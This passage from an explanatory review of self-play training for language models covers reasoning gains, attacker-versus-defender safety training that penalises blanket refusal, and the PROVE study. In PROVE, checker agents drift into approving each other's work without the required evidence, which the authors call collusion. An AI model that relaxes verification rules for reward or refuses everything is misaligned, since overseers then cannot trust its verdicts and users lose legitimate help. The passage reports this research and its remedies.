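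Training can also stay stable without teaching a model much that is new. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) studied models that had learned by setting themselves programming tasks, in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*. These models solved more problems than the original models did when given a few attempts at each, but the original models did slightly better when given many. The latter difference wasn't statistically significant. Self-play seems mainly to have made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. Their outputs also became less varied during training, which leaves fewer chances to discover a different approach. The study tested only two small models with one training method, so larger models may behave differently.

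### Refusing everything

Self-play can also train a model to resist harmful requests. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model tries to get harmful answers from another. If every request were harmful, the defender could win every round by refusing, without learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Always refusing is a degenerate strategy in the game designers' sense, and it would make the model useless to ordinary users.

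The researchers therefore make half of the starting requests harmless. The defender gets one reward for avoiding harmful answers and another for refusing only when it should. If each is worth 1 point, a defender that refuses everything always earns the first, but it gains a point from the second on half the requests and loses a point on the other half, so it averages 1 point per request. A defender that judges every request correctly averages 2. This is a good argument for the design, but the main experiments don't include a run without harmless requests, so they don't measure how much the design matters.

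The finished models gave fewer harmful answers and still answered most harmless requests. One model with 14 billion parameters answered 96.3% of the harmless requests on one test, up from 95.6% before the training, and 96.9% on another, down from 99.2%. A model that started with its safety training removed fell further on the second test, from 99.2% to 80.6%. Defenders trained by self-play also resisted attacks better than defenders trained on a fixed set of attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI reported stable training and better robustness on held-out tests for GPT-Red, its own work of this kind.

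### Approving work without evidence

Two copies can also fail when they check each other's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents over ten episodes. In each episode, both agents complete a task, exchange messages, and accept or reject each other's work. They are supposed to accept work only after receiving the other agent's complete work log. The logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but the messages have room for only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject everything.

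Both agents get 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth. About 87% of the work is correct, so accepting it unseen earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it unseen earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule is therefore repeatedly told it was wrong. It writes a private note after each episode, and eventually it relaxes the rule in one of these notes. One agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepted the work.

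With Qwen3.6-27B, no agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but all of them had done so by the sixth. Both agents accepted in 65% of episodes overall. The model's weights don't change during these episodes. The drift comes from accurate feedback that builds up in the agents' memory, so it can happen in a model with no self-play training. Luo and colleagues argue that training on the same rewards would reinforce it.

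They call this collusion, but it doesn't require any agreement between the agents, because each earns more by accepting, no matter what the other does. An untrained agent still accepted without the log in 69% of its verdicts when its partner was trained to follow the rule, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained.

An obvious remedy is to penalise the acceptance of bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns +1, a wrong one costs 1, and wrongly accepting bad work costs an extra λ. If a share *p* of the work is correct, rejecting becomes the better choice only when

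λ > (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*)

The extra penalty has to exceed about 11 when workers are correct 87% of the time and 36 when they are correct 95% of the time, so the problem becomes harder to fix this way as workers get better.

Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with rewards for basing verdicts on evidence. Without the log, rejecting the work earned 0 and accepting it earned −1, whether or not the work was good. With the log, a correct verdict earned +1 and a wrong one earned −1. After 192 training interactions, both agents accepted work without the log in 1% of episodes on new tasks, and they did their own work about as well as before. When the message limit was lifted and the full log arrived, they still accepted the work 92% of the time. This is a strong result for one rule in one environment, but it depends on a check, outside the agents' control, that the evidence really arrived.

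### How much of this is new?

Overfitting to a fixed partner looks much the same in language models as it did in air hockey, and the solver that answered everything in Python behaved like agents that exploit faulty simulators. The solver that learned to agree with itself settled into something like the mediocre stable states described earlier, but its failure is harder to notice because it earns a perfect reward, while two fighters who never attack score zero.

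In chess, an equilibrium strategy protects a player against any opponent. When a task-setter writes problems for a solver, the two can be in equilibrium even though the solver has learned nothing, for example if the task-setter uses a random test and the solver no longer attempts the tasks. Even a proof that training converges would therefore give little assurance that the solver had learned anything.

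When the copies share an interest, a task-setter has a reason to avoid impossible tasks, but two checkers also both get more reward when they approve work they haven't seen. This problem doesn't arise in a zero-sum game like Go.

Blind spots are the least studied of these problems in language models. Most of the experiments measure average scores on standard tests, which is like judging KataGo by its wins against ordinary opponents. The safety experiments are a partial exception, because they also included three automated attack methods that adapt to the model. All three succeeded less often after self-play, but the most effective one still succeeded between 62% and 80% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker trained against the finished model, as in the Go experiments, might succeed more often.
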